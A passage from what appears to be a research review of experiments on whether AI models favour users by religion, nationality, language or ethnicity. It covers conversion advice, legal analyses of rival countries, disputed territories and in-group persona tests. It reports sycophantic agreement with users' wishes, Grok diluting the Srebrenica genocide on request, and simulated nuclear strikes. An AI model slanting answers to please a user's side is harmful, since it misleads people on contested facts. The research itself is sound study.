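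A realistic test is harder to design because a fan who asks "Did we get robbed?" reveals both an allegiance and an opinion, and a model could be responding to either. To separate the two, researchers could keep the "we", remove the complaint, and ask the same question about the same play as a fan of each team.

### Advice on changing religion

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment on religion, asked assistants about conversion. In each question, a lifelong member of one faith felt drawn toward another and asked for the assistant's thoughts. The questions covered 14 categories: Catholics, Evangelical and mainline Protestants, Sunni and Shiite Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists, Sikhs, Jews, Bahá'ís, Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. Each could be the person's current faith or the one they were considering,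 which makes 14 × 13 = 182 questions. Twenty models answered all of them, giving 3,640 answers.

GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral. Six people also scored 28 of the answers, and GPT-5.4 was within one point of their consensus in 88% of comparisons. For each faith r, J is a model's average score when the user wants to join it and L is the average when the user wants to leave it. With R faiths in total, Israelsen and colleagues define two measures:

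- supportiveness = (1/R) × Σ (J_r + L_r − 8)
- asymmetry = (1/R) × Σ |J_r − L_r|

The 8 is twice the neutral score, so a model that is neutral about every change has a supportiveness of zero. Asymmetry measures how differently a model treats joining and leaving the same faith, regardless of whether it is encouraging in general.

An invented example with only two faiths shows how the measures differ. Suppose a model scores a move from A to B at 6 and a move from B to A at 3. Faith A then has a J of 3 and an L of 6, while faith B has a J of 6 and an L of 3. Supportiveness is 3 + 6 − 8 = 1 for both faiths, and asymmetry is 3. A second model that scores both moves at 6 has a supportiveness of 4 and an asymmetry of zero. The second model encourages users moving in either direction but does not favor either faith.

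The three Claude models in the experiment had negative supportiveness, meaning they discouraged conversion on average. The other 17 models encouraged it. Israelsen and colleagues connect this encouragement to sycophancy, since the models tended to support the wish the user had expressed. The researchers consider it defensible to encourage or discourage conversion if a model does the same for every faith.

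None of the 20 models did so. All of them favoured joining the Catholic Church over leaving it, and leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses over joining them. But for nine of the 14 categories, the models disagreed too much for the researchers to report a shared preference. Buddhism came out even on average only because some models strongly favoured it and others strongly disfavoured it.

Unequal treatment can be justified. GPT-5.4 advised a Protestant against rushing to join the Jehovah's Witnesses, warning that the organisation shuns people who leave. That warning is relevant to the decision and would not be needed for a faith that lets members leave freely. Israelsen and colleagues therefore report asymmetry without calling all of it bias.

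Grok 4.20 had the highest asymmetry, and its answers about Catholicism and Buddhism are harder to defend. It told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism that they did not need to abandon Catholicism to meditate, and warned against "spiritual tourism". It told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that the attraction "may be what Christians call grace". The first answer scored 2 and the second 7. Both answers also advised patience and described the differences in doctrine, so the favouritism lay mostly in how the model interpreted each person's attraction to the other religion.

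#### Approval, preference and loyalty

The conversion questions can separate approval of the user's wish from a preference between faiths. Let w be the model's general approval of conversion and p its preference for Catholicism over Buddhism. The two scores are then:

- Buddhist to Catholic = 4 + w + p
- Catholic to Buddhist = 4 + w − p

Grok's scores were 7 and 2. Their average is 4.5, so w is 0.5, and p is half their difference, 2.5. In these two answers, Grok barely approved of conversion in general but strongly preferred Catholicism. This preference is a baseline lean because it favoured the Catholic side whether a Catholic or a Buddhist was asking.

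Siding with a believer against a rival faith would be a third effect. If a model is loyal to the user's current faith, and this loyalty, g, makes it discourage leaving, both scores would fall by the same amount and their average would show only w − g. A model with strong approval and strong loyalty would then look the same as a model with neither. Claude's discouraging answers might therefore reflect loyalty to the user's current faith or only caution about large decisions, and the scores cannot show which.

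One of the researchers' checks comes close to addressing this. For three models and four of the categories, they changed the user's old faith from a lifelong practice to something that had never been central. A model loyal to the user's group should have become more willing to accept a weakly attached member leaving. Israelsen and colleagues report that such changes in phrasing moved the scores somewhat but did not greatly change how the faiths compared. They ran this check to see whether the main results would hold, and the four categories (Catholic, Jewish, Jehovah's Witness and atheist) do not include two rival branches of Islam or two of the main Christian traditions.

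A person considering conversion is also an unusual group member, because they have already begun to identify with the other faith. An answer that pleases them may displease their group. DeepSeek v3.1 even wrote as a member of the new faith, telling an agnostic drawn to the Latter-day Saints that "we believe in continuing revelation". An assistant's answer to a potential convert is therefore poor evidence of how it would answer a committed Sunni who asks whether Shiites are right about a point of doctrine.

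#### Sunnis and Shiites, Catholics and Evangelicals

The 182 questions include conversions in both directions between Sunni and Shiite Islam and between Catholic and Evangelical Christianity. The reported results are mostly averages for each faith, which can hide a strong preference within one pair. Suppose a model gives 6 to every Shiite who wants to become Sunni and 2 to every Sunni who wants to become Shiite, but is neutral about all other conversions. Because the Sunni averages cover 13 other faiths, the gap between joining and leaving Sunni Islam would be only 4/13, or about 0.3 points. Averaged across all 20 models, joining and leaving are treated close to evenly for both branches of Islam, but this is almost no evidence of how models compare the two.

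The sample answers include a comparison within Christianity, broadly defined, but not between Catholics and Evangelicals. GPT-5.4 scored its own advice to a Protestant 5 when the user was leaving for the Orthodox Church and 2 when the user was leaving for the Jehovah's Witnesses. Because both users were leaving the same faith, the example shows a difference between destinations but can't show whether the user's identity matters. Israelsen and colleagues have released their data as part of a benchmark called AllFaith, which other researchers could use to calculate scores for the missing pairs. Those scores still wouldn't separate approval of a religion from loyalty to the user's group.

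### Shared faith in letters and personal advice

Assistants readily emphasise a shared religion when they write for other people. In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for short emails from a financial adviser to a client about investing in global stocks, buying a house or buying life insurance. The adviser and the client could each be Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion. Three researchers separately entered every prompt, producing 432 emails.

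When the adviser and client had the same faith, the emails appealed openly to that faith in 24 of 27 combinations of religion, subject and model. The three exceptions were all Hindu pairs discussing stocks. When only the adviser had a stated faith, the emails still used it in 21 of 27 combinations, although nothing suggested that the client shared it. When the prompt named no religion, the emails never mentioned one.

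Khan and colleagues call all of this religious framing bias, which seems too broad. When a prompt specifies that both the adviser and the client are Muslim, a writer might reasonably assume that the email should mention Islam. Imposing the adviser's religion on a client whose religion isn't given is a clearer mistake. In both cases, the prompt gives the religion of characters in the scenario but not of the person asking for the email. Every prompt also asked the model to stress the importance of the purchase, so the experiment could detect changes in language but not whether clients of one faith got better advice.

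Some tests of personalization treat adaptation to the user's own faith as a success. *LUCid* (2026) uses an LLM judge to check whether an answer is compatible with the likely norms of the user's religion on matters such as food, alcohol, worship and family roles. This is sensible for planning a dinner menu, but the judge's instructions add the rule that an answer should not "unnecessarily conflict with the user's likely religious values". On a question about a rival sect, an assistant might satisfy that rule by telling each believer that their own side is right, depending on how the judge interprets "unnecessarily".

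### Rival sects and neighbouring faiths

Sunnis and Shiites disagree about who should have led the Muslim community after Muhammad's death. Researchers could easily test whether an assistant sides with the user's sect by asking it this question as a Sunni, as a Shiite and as someone who states no faith. No such experiment appears to exist for these groups, for Hindus and Muslims in India, or for Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. The available studies measure how models represent these groups when the user's faith is unknown.

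*IslamicMMLU* (2026) tested 26 models with 800 questions on which the four Sunni schools of law give different answers. A model with no preference would choose each school 25% of the time. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali school 35.6% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash divided its choices almost evenly. After a correction for the number of models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5's preference remained statistically significant. These are baseline preferences among Sunni schools, so they don't show how a model compares Sunnis with Shiites or whether it would change its choice for a Hanafi or Hanbali user.

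The Indian evidence likewise concerns models' defaults. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) examined model-written stories about life rituals in four Indian states and found that Hindus were overrepresented in all four relative to their share of the population. The overrepresentation persisted in Rajasthan, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh even when the prompt asked for diversity. Khan and colleagues also cite work by Sadhu and colleagues, who found that models often place Islam in negative contexts and Hinduism in positive ones. Muslim and Hindu users alike might encounter these defaults.

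Northern Ireland barely features in this literature. *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) found that Catholics, Protestants and Presbyterians were among the religious groups that English-language models were most biased against in a British context. However, it tested models that fill in missing words, not assistants that answer questions, and bias against both communities doesn't show which one an assistant would favour when a Catholic or a Protestant is asking.

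Believers can also get a sectarian answer without telling the assistant anything about themselves. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the chatbot WisQu draws explicitly on Shia thought, while most other Islamic chatbots follow Sunni thought. A requester-swap test could find no side-taking in any of these chatbots, because each might give every user the same answer. If Shiites choose WisQu and Sunnis choose its competitors, both groups will still hear mostly from their own side. According to the paper, this can strengthen a community's trust in the answers but may also deepen the division between the sects.

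## Experiments on conflicts between nations and ethnic groups

People affected by a conflict may ask an assistant whether an attack was legal, how many people it killed or who owns a piece of land. Stating the user's nationality changes the answers to legal questions a good deal, but rarely moves them consistently toward the user's country. Asking in one side's language often moves the answer closer to that side's position. This language effect is harder to interpret, because it can occur even if the model's answers don't depend on who is asking.

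### How models judge the same act by rival countries

In their main study, Abboud and colleagues left the user out and tested how models treat the countries. They gave seven open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China pairs of legal scenarios that differed only in which country was the aggressor and which was the target. Each model analysed 800 pairs, 5,600 in total. The model had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or argue the target's case. Half of the 32 country pairings were rivals, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other half were controls, either fictional countries or real ones without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany.

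An LLM judge compared the two answers on five dimensions: loaded language, how serious the harm sounded, the depth of the arguments, the choice of legal standards, and how directly the answer assigned responsibility. The judge scored each dimension from 0 (no inconsistency) to 3, so a pair could score up to 15. All seven models treated rivals less consistently than controls. The gap was smallest for Gemma-4-31B (2.95 for rivals and 2.45 for controls) and largest for Qwen3.5-122B (4.96 and 2.85). In one scenario, an army abducts children and forces them to fight. Mistral Small 3.2 discussed genocide when Azerbaijan had taken Armenian children, but not when Armenia had taken Azerbaijani children.

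Much of the gap for the two Qwen models came from objections to the scenario, such as saying that Yemen's forces could not carry out the bombing. In 22% of the rival pairs, Qwen3.5-122B disputed the facts or a country's status for only one of the two countries. Excluding all pairs with such objections lowered its score for rivals from 4.96 to 3.27. Telling the model to accept the stated facts also lowered the score, by 1.08 points.

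The judge also named the country that came out better in each comparison. Where there was a clear favourite, Israel came out ahead of Iran and South Korea ahead of North Korea in 89% of pairs, Ukraine ahead of Russia in 86%, and the United States ahead of China in 76%. For Israel and Palestine, Saudi Arabia and Yemen, and China and Taiwan, the favourite changed when the judge received a different prompt. The fictional country Aurelia also came out ahead of its fictional rival Ferrum in 76% of pairs, so a lean of that size does not have to be political.

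Some of these apparent preferences may come from the judge. As with Israel, several countries' advantages shrank when Abboud and colleagues hid the names from the judge. The share of pairs favouring the United States fell from 79% to 54%, South Korea's from 84% to 65%, and Ukraine's from 82% to 72%. Kosovo's advantage over Serbia barely changed. The average inconsistency score stayed almost the same because it measures how unequal two answers are, whichever country benefits.

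### When the user states a nationality

To test for side-taking, Abboud and colleagues kept the countries in the same roles and changed only the first line of the prompt. The user was "a law student from" the aggressor country, a law student from the target country, or just a law student. They used 128 scenarios involving rivals, each with the roles both ways round, which gave 256 pairs of answers per model for each of three comparisons:

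- **Net:** a student from the aggressor country and a student from the target country.
- **Softening:** a student from the aggressor country and one who names no country.
- **Hardening:** a student who names no country and one from the target country.

Suppose Russia bombs a Ukrainian town. Softening would mean that a Russian student gets a more lenient analysis of Russia's conduct than a student of unknown nationality. Hardening would mean that a Ukrainian student gets a harsher analysis than the student of unknown nationality.

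The judge's input left out the students' introductions but identified the countries involved. Both answers concerned the same countries in the same roles, so any bias the judge had toward one country should largely cancel out.

A pair counts as +1 if the answer shifted toward the student's country, −1 if it shifted away and 0 if it did neither. The index is the average, so it runs from −1 to 1. For Qwen3.5-397B, 21% of net pairs shifted toward the student's country and 9% shifted away, so its index is 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12.

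| Model | Toward | Away | Net | Softening | Hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21% | 9% | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 33% | 23% | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 21% | 15% | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20% | 14% | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 7% | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 26% | 21% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23% | 20% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

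After a correction for testing seven models, the net shift was statistically significant only for Qwen3.5-397B. Both Qwen models significantly softened their analysis for students from the aggressor country, and no model significantly hardened its analysis for students from the target country. But all seven net shifts were positive. If the models were independent and had no tendency either way, all seven would fall on the same side only about 2% of the time. The models probably favor the user's country slightly in general, but the effect is too small to establish for most of them individually.

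The Qwen models may have softened because mentioning any nationality made them more cautious about condemning a state, rather than because they favoured the aggressor's citizens. Their hardening figures are slightly negative, which means that students from the target country also tended to get a more lenient analysis of the aggressor than students who named no country. If the models also favoured the student's country, that would add to the caution for students from the aggressor country and counteract it for students from the target country. The negative figures are too small to confirm this explanation, but they make the net comparison a better measure of side-taking than softening alone.

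Softening and hardening should add up to roughly the net shift, since together they cover the distance between the two students. For MiniMax-M2.7 they add up to −0.08, but the net shift was +0.11. This mismatch is a reason not to read much into any single figure.

#### Large changes with no consistent direction

The students' introductions changed the answers much more than the index shows, because differences can cancel out at two stages. On the 15-point inconsistency scale, the answers to the two students differed by an average of 2.06 to 4.22 points, depending on the model.

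Within a pair, one answer may be more favourable to the aggressor in one respect and less favourable in another. For example, if the Russian student's answer describes the bombing in milder language (2 for framing) and the Ukrainian student's answer includes an extra legal defence of Russia (2 for argument), the inconsistency is 2 + 2 = 4, but the shift toward either student's country is 2 − 2 = 0. Shifts can also cancel across pairs. If a quarter of pairs shift toward the student's country and a quarter shift away, the index is zero even though half of the pairs shifted.

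Much of the change was probably unrelated to nationality. These models wrote each answer one word at a time, almost always choosing the most likely next word, so a different opening line can change an early word and everything after it. When Abboud and colleagues reworded the opening line without describing the user, the answers about rival countries still differed by an average of 2.5 points, compared with an average of about 3.3 for the two students across the seven models.

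The lack of a consistent direction means that neither a Ukrainian nor a Russian student could count on the assistant to take their side, but the two could still receive different legal analyses of the same attack.

The net shifts are small compared with those that party labels produced in the questionnaire experiments, though differences between the tests may explain part of the contrast. A law student from Russia does not necessarily support the Russian government, whereas a user who identifies as a conservative Republican has stated a political allegiance. Two of the four tasks also told the model which country to defend, so the student's nationality could have little effect on the conclusion. A user who wrote "We were attacked again last night" might get a stronger reaction.

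#### Requests to take power from a rival

Nationality can also affect whether an assistant helps at all. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models requests for help gaining power, reducing someone else's power, or taking power from another person or group. The system prompt gave the user's country, and the request gave the nationality of the other party, as in "a Chinese logistics supervisor". The researchers then swapped the two nationalities.

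Refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. The odds of refusal were 16% lower when users from other countries sought to take power from the United States than when American users sought to take power from others. When the request involved gaining power at nobody's expense, the models slightly favoured American users instead. Models from American and Chinese developers behaved alike.

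Reversing both nationalities at once cannot show whether a model sides with the user, because a model that always did so would help in both directions. Martorell and colleagues therefore also estimated the effects of the two nationalities separately. The pattern for power grabs came mostly from models refusing least often when the target was American. The models also refused more often when the user's or the target's country was China or one of its allies, even when no power was at stake. These preferences and cautions about particular countries may mean that a Chinese user gets less help, but they don't amount to siding with American users.

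### Language as an identity cue

Most people never tell an assistant their nationality, so researchers studying disputes between countries that speak different languages have often used the user's language as a stand-in for the user's side.

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) was an early large test. Its dataset, BorderLines, contains 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages about 251 disputed territories. The questions ask, in English and in each claimant's main language, which claimant a territory belongs to. For 161 of the territories, the dataset records which country is in control, so the researchers could count how often a model named that country.

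GPT-4 named the controlling country 76.9% of the time when the question was in that country's language and 63.2% of the time when it was in a rival claimant's. Li and colleagues divide the difference by the second figure to get a relative bias:

(76.9 − 63.2) / 63.2 ≈ 0.22, or 22%

A model that gave the same answer in every language would score zero for bias. BLOOM-7.1B, a smaller open model, named the controlling country 71.6% of the time when asked in that country's language and 36.9% of the time when asked in a rival's, a bias of 94%. These models are long out of date, but the design has influenced later work.

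When asked about Crimea, GPT-4 answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian. In Russian it added that most countries recognise the peninsula as Ukrainian, and in Ukrainian it mentioned that the annexation was illegal. On the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most countries regard as Syrian, it answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic. When the system prompt told GPT-4 to answer "As a UN peacekeeper", the relative bias fell to 10%, and the Russian answer on Crimea changed to "Ukraine", matching the Ukrainian one. But the same instruction changed the Arabic answer on the Golan Heights to "Syria", while the Hebrew answer remained "Israel".

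Li and colleagues compare this behaviour to sycophancy, suggesting that the language leads the model to adopt one side's perspective. They also suggest that the model learned different versions of the facts from text in different languages. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

#### Death tolls in the attacker's and the victims' languages

Steinert and Kazenwadel selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of armed conflicts, then asked GPT-3.5 how many people each strike had killed. They repeated every question 50 times in each side's language. Its death tolls averaged 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

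GPT-3.5 also replied more often in the attacker's language that it knew of no such event, doing so 50 times in Hebrew and 7 times in Arabic, and 52 times in Turkish but never in Kurdish. Some Turkish answers instead described a different event, the killing of 13 Turkish captives by the Kurdish militant group PKK. If such evasive answers counted as reports of zero deaths, the gap between the languages would exceed 50% on average.

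When the researchers asked more generally what had happened in an airstrike, the word "terrorist" appeared more than six times as often in Hebrew answers as in Arabic ones. Kurdish answers mentioned the killing of children ten times as often as Turkish ones. The researchers also ran a smaller check with GPT-4, on ten strikes from each conflict, and found the same pattern in the death tolls and evasive answers.

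#### Later experiments

The language of the prompt still affects recent models' answers, but not always in favour of the country where it is spoken. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven small open-weight chat models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes, such as the shooting down of an aircraft. Switching from English to Chinese moved five models toward China and two away from it, a split that chance could explain. The clearest shift was in the French-made Mistral 7B, which disfavoured France in English (−1.46 on a log-odds scale, where zero is neutral) and slightly favoured it in French (+0.45). That comparison is shaky because in English Mistral gave only about 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers.

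A model's answer can change with the script in which a question is written. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) asked a model that had been modified to stop it refusing requests whether the Republic of China (Taiwan) is part of the People's Republic of China. The model answered no when the question was in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, and yes when it was in the simplified characters used in mainland China. Both questions were in Chinese, so a poor translation between languages can't explain the contradiction.

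National rivalries over history produce milder differences. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models in 12 languages about 21 disputes over who invented or discovered something, collecting about 76,000 answers. When the question was in the language of a claimant's country, the odds that the answer named that claimant were 80% higher, after adjustment for answer length and other factors. In the dispute over whether Russia's Alexander Popov or Italy's Guglielmo Marconi invented the radio, answers named Popov 85% of the time in Russian and about half the time in other languages.

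The Russian answers added Popov without dropping Marconi. Dominant figures, including Marconi, Bell and Newton, appeared in 98% to 100% of answers in every language, and only 4.6% of all answers presented one claimant as the undisputed inventor. Russian speakers were therefore more likely to hear about both men, while people who asked in other languages often heard only about Popov's rivals. Leaving Popov out is more likely to be unfair than including him.

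### Separating the user's side from the training text

As with Chupilkin's results on the war in Ukraine, a model's answers may differ between languages because it guesses which side the user is on, or only because the training text differs. Several other results fit the training-text explanation better. For example, language also changes decisions that don't involve choosing a national side. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, when its position was desperate, launched nuclear weapons in 90% of runs in English and 43% in Japanese. The way Japanese texts discuss nuclear weapons could plausibly cause this difference. The model may also have been trying to please Japanese users, but that would involve guessing their attitude to nuclear weapons, not their loyalty in a conflict.

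*The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) had Llama 4 Maverick negotiate on behalf of "Hellenia", a stand-in for Greece. The model's coercion score rose from 0.645 when it negotiated in English to 0.765 in Turkish, while its willingness to compromise did not change significantly. Accommodating Turkish speakers could have made the model more conciliatory toward Turkey. The paper suggests that Turkish texts may portray the Greek position as hostile, and that the model reproduced this portrayal when playing the Greek side.

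The casualty estimates also partly reflect poor recall, which can cause errors even if the model makes no guess about the user. Steinert and Kazenwadel searched for news reports of the same airstrikes. The Arabic reports gave death tolls close to those in the international database, but GPT-3.5's Arabic answers were considerably higher than both. The model had apparently confused individual strikes with deadlier, more famous ones or with cumulative totals. The researchers found a Turkish-language report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, which may explain why GPT-3.5 so often answered that it had no information about them.

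Guey and colleagues' results are less decisive. Asking the question in a claimant's home language helped him more if his country commemorated him heavily, with holidays, statues or banknotes. This supports the training-text explanation, because commemoration produces a lot of text in the national language. But the same result could also arise if the model inferred the user's nationality and favored that nation's best-known heroes as the ones the user would care about most.

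Language can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to either side. Martorell and colleagues translated their English requests into seven other languages and found that individual models tended to refuse more often in some languages than in others. There was almost no agreement between models on which languages had more refusals, and the differences were just as evident in requests that shifted no power. The fact that a single model is less helpful in Hindi than in English is therefore weak evidence of hostility toward Indians.

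Researchers could separate identity from language by varying both in the same experiment. In the following invented scores, positive numbers favour Ukraine.

| Question asked in | Nationality not given | User says they are Ukrainian | User says they are Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | +2.0 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| Russian | +0.6 | +1.4 | +0.6 |

With no stated nationality, the gap between the languages is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. It falls to 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 when the user is identified as Ukrainian, and is also 0.6 when the user is identified as Russian. The model had therefore been inferring nationality from language, which accounted for 0.8 of the original gap. The remaining 0.6 comes from the language itself.

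None of the language experiments described here used such a grid. Martorell and colleagues varied both language and nationality, but in separate sets of requests, and they tested nationality only in English. The grid would also help with disputes in which the user's language doesn't indicate their side. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) can ask about the Aegean islands in Turkish and in Greek, but it has only one local language for the blockade of Qatar, because all the countries involved speak Arabic.

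### Ethnic conflicts

Researchers have studied ethnic groups even less directly than nations. In a simple test, one user would say "I'm a Serb" and another "I'm a Bosniak", and both would ask the same question about the war in Bosnia. No such experiment seems to be available for that war or any other ethnic conflict, including the one between Turks and Kurds, or for Sunnis and Shiites.

Steinert and Kazenwadel's Turkish–Kurdish comparison is the nearest substitute, because language is one of the main differences between the two groups. It still measures the effect of the question's language, not the person's ethnicity. A Kurd who asks in Turkish would presumably get the lower death tolls and the more frequent denials, even though the strikes targeted Kurds.

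Two studies that vary who the user is suggest a direct test would be worth running. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen3 were highly sensitive to a user's ethnicity. In some kinds of task, answers to more than half of the questions differed between Black and White users or between women and men. The questions did not involve a conflict between the groups, so a different answer did not mean the model was siding with one against the other.

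*ConsistencyAI* (2025), which compares the facts that models give to different demographic groups, comes closer. Of all its topics, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict produced the widest spread of consistency scores between models. Mistral Medium 3.1 had the lowest score of any model on any topic, although some of its answers were empty or unusable for technical reasons. An answer from Qwen3 stressed that Arab leaders had rejected the United Nations plan to partition Palestine. Omitting or downplaying such a point can change who seems responsible without making any sentence false. A low consistency score shows that the facts varied, but not whether models gave Palestinians or Israelis more of their own side's case.

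A user can also get one side's version of an ethnic conflict by asking for it. In *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026), a user asked Grok 4 to revise a summary of the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Bosniak men and boys. International courts have ruled that the massacre was genocide, but the user wanted the summary to treat this as an open question. Grok complied, replacing "genocide" with words such as "killings" and mentioning the legal ruling only later, as one perspective among others. This kind of pressure caused more failures than anything else the paper tested.

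The user in the Srebrenica case never mentioned being a Serb, so the case shows that Grok gave in to a request, but not that the user's ethnicity influenced it. Repeating the request as a Serb, as a Bosniak and as someone who gives no background would show whether stated ethnicity also affects the answer. A neutral question about what happened at Srebrenica would be a harder test, because the assistant would have to guess which version the person wanted.

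## Experiments that give the model a group identity of its own

A model told "You are a Republican" is playing a role, so its Republican opinions are weak evidence of how it would treat a user who says "I am a Republican". *GermanPartiesQA* found that the two kinds of prompt had similar effects on ChatGPT-3.5, but in Fu and colleagues' experiment a model's persona barely affected how much it changed its answers to suit the user.

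Assigned personas are still informative because the prompt usually gives little detail and the model has to fill in the rest. If a model that plays a Republican also becomes harsher about Democrats, or less willing to accept a correct answer from one, it must have learned how partisans treat their rivals. It could draw on the same pattern when it writes for a Republican.

### Sentences that begin "We are" and "They are"

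In an early experiment, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) looked for such a pattern without assigning any identity. For *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, they had 56 models write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". After discarding very short and repetitive ones, they kept about two thousand sentences per model and used a separate language model to classify each as positive, neutral or negative.

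Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of sentence with odds ratios. The odds of a positive sentence are the share that are positive divided by the share that are not. In-group solidarity is the odds that a "We are" sentence is positive, divided by the same odds for a "They are" sentence. Out-group hostility is the odds that a "They are" sentence is negative, divided by the same odds for a "We are" sentence. A ratio of 1 means no difference. They estimated the ratios with logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. For solidarity, the equation is:

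log-odds of a positive sentence = α + β₁ × in-group + β₂ × variety of words + β₃ × length

"In-group" is 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 for a "They are" sentence, and the odds ratio is e raised to the power β₁. The other two terms control for differences in vocabulary and length, which could otherwise be mistaken for differences in attitude.

Across the models, the odds ratio was 1.93 for solidarity and 2.15 for hostility. With a solidarity ratio of 1.93, if 30% of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, about 45% of its "We are" sentences would be, not nearly 60%. In web text that developers often use to train models, the ratios were 1.68 and 1.69. For most of the models, neither ratio differed significantly from the corresponding ratio for human writing.

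However, "they" does not always refer to a rival, as in one model's sentence "They are in the business of collecting a fee". Another model wrote "We are a group of talented young people", which sounds like a company's website, so part of the solidarity may come from the way organisations advertise themselves. When Hu and colleagues controlled for the topic of each sentence in 51 of the models, 44 still showed solidarity and 37 still showed hostility.

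The pattern became much stronger when the researchers further trained three families of small models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The odds ratio for solidarity rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and the one for hostility from 1.82 to 6.50. If a fifth of a model's "We are" sentences were negative, those hostility ratios would correspond to 31% and 62% of its "They are" sentences being negative. A version of GPT-2 trained on Republican tweets wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America".

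The researchers then trained GPT-2 on the tweets with the positive sentences about "we" and the negative sentences about "they" removed. Both ratios fell to about their original level or below it. A model can therefore learn to praise one side and insult the other from fairly ordinary political text, and developers could prevent much of this by filtering out such sentences.

Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, mostly had ratios below 2. But they needed a different prompt, and changing the prompt alone raised some models' scores and lowered others'. In pairs of models of the same size, instruction training reduced hostility but had no significant effect on solidarity.

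The pattern also appears in real conversations. In WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, the assistant's sentences had a solidarity ratio of 1.71 and a hostility ratio of 1.40. The users' sentences were more partisan, with ratios of 2.17 and 2.20, respectively. Some of the assistant's "we" sentences presumably come from letters and stories that users asked it to write, so these figures do not show that it adopted the users' groups as its own.

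### Endorsing one side and rejecting the other

The next experiments assigned the model an identity and tested whether it moved more toward its own side's values or away from the other side's. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) began with culture. They gave GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 eight statements favoring individualism and nine favoring collectivism, in six languages. In English, French and German, the persona was "a person attributing extremely more importance to Individualism". In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, it was the collectivist equivalent. The models rated their agreement from 1 to 9, a hundred times per statement, with and without the persona.

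In English, GPT-3.5's agreement with individualist statements rose from 7.00 to 8.49, while its agreement with collectivist statements fell from 7.37 to 3.41. Averaged over the six languages, GPT-3.5's agreement with the other side's values fell 3.45 times as much as its agreement with its own side's values rose. The ratio was 5.18 for Gemini and 1.84 for Llama. The researchers concluded that negativity toward the out-group exceeded positivity toward the in-group, as it often does in human prejudice.

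For politics, *I Am Not Them* and *Persona Setting Pitfall* used the same two prompts. One described a Democrat who wants more government services so that everyone can live decently, and the other a Republican who wants fewer services and more left to the free market. The model then rated six Republican and six Democratic statements on a scale from −3 to 3. The Republican statements included a ban on abortion unless the woman's life is at risk and the claim that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. The Democratic ones included legal marijuana for personal use, regulation of corporations to protect the environment, and adoption by same-sex couples.

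The comparison between endorsement and rejection is flawed in both papers because the scale left unequal room for agreement to rise and fall. Without a persona, GPT-3.5 already rated its agreement with individualist statements in English at 7.00 out of 9, so that rating could rise by only 2 points, while its rating for collectivist statements could fall by 6.37. The table therefore also gives each change as a share of the largest change the scale allowed.

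| Model and persona | Rise for own side's values | Share of possible rise | Fall for other side's values | Share of possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, cultural (six languages) | 1.15 | 71% | 3.96 | 61% |
| GPT-3.5, Republican | 1.71 | 38% | 1.79 | 35% |
| GPT-3.5, Democrat | −0.21 | none | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4o, Republican | 2.43 | 54% | 2.97 | 55% |
| GPT-4o, Democrat | 0.41 | 72% | 1.02 | 69% |

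On this measure, endorsement and rejection are about equal in most rows. The cultural personas moved slightly further toward their own side than against the other. The large ratios in *I Am Not Them* mostly reflect how agreeable GPT-3.5 was before it had a persona.

The Democratic persona for GPT-3.5 is the exception. Its agreement with Democratic values did not rise, although it could have risen by 0.85 points, while its rejection of Republican values clearly increased. A persona can therefore make a model reject the other side's values more without making it agree more with its own side's. This is a single result from an old model, and it was no longer significant when the researchers turned off the randomness in the model's answers.

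### What obedience can explain

Neither paper is good evidence that the models prefer their own side, because the models may only have been obeying instructions. A good actor who plays a Republican should agree with Republican statements and reject Democratic ones, and nobody would conclude that the actor dislikes Democrats. This objection is especially strong against the cultural personas, since telling a model to attach "extremely more importance" to individualism practically instructs it to rate collectivism lower.

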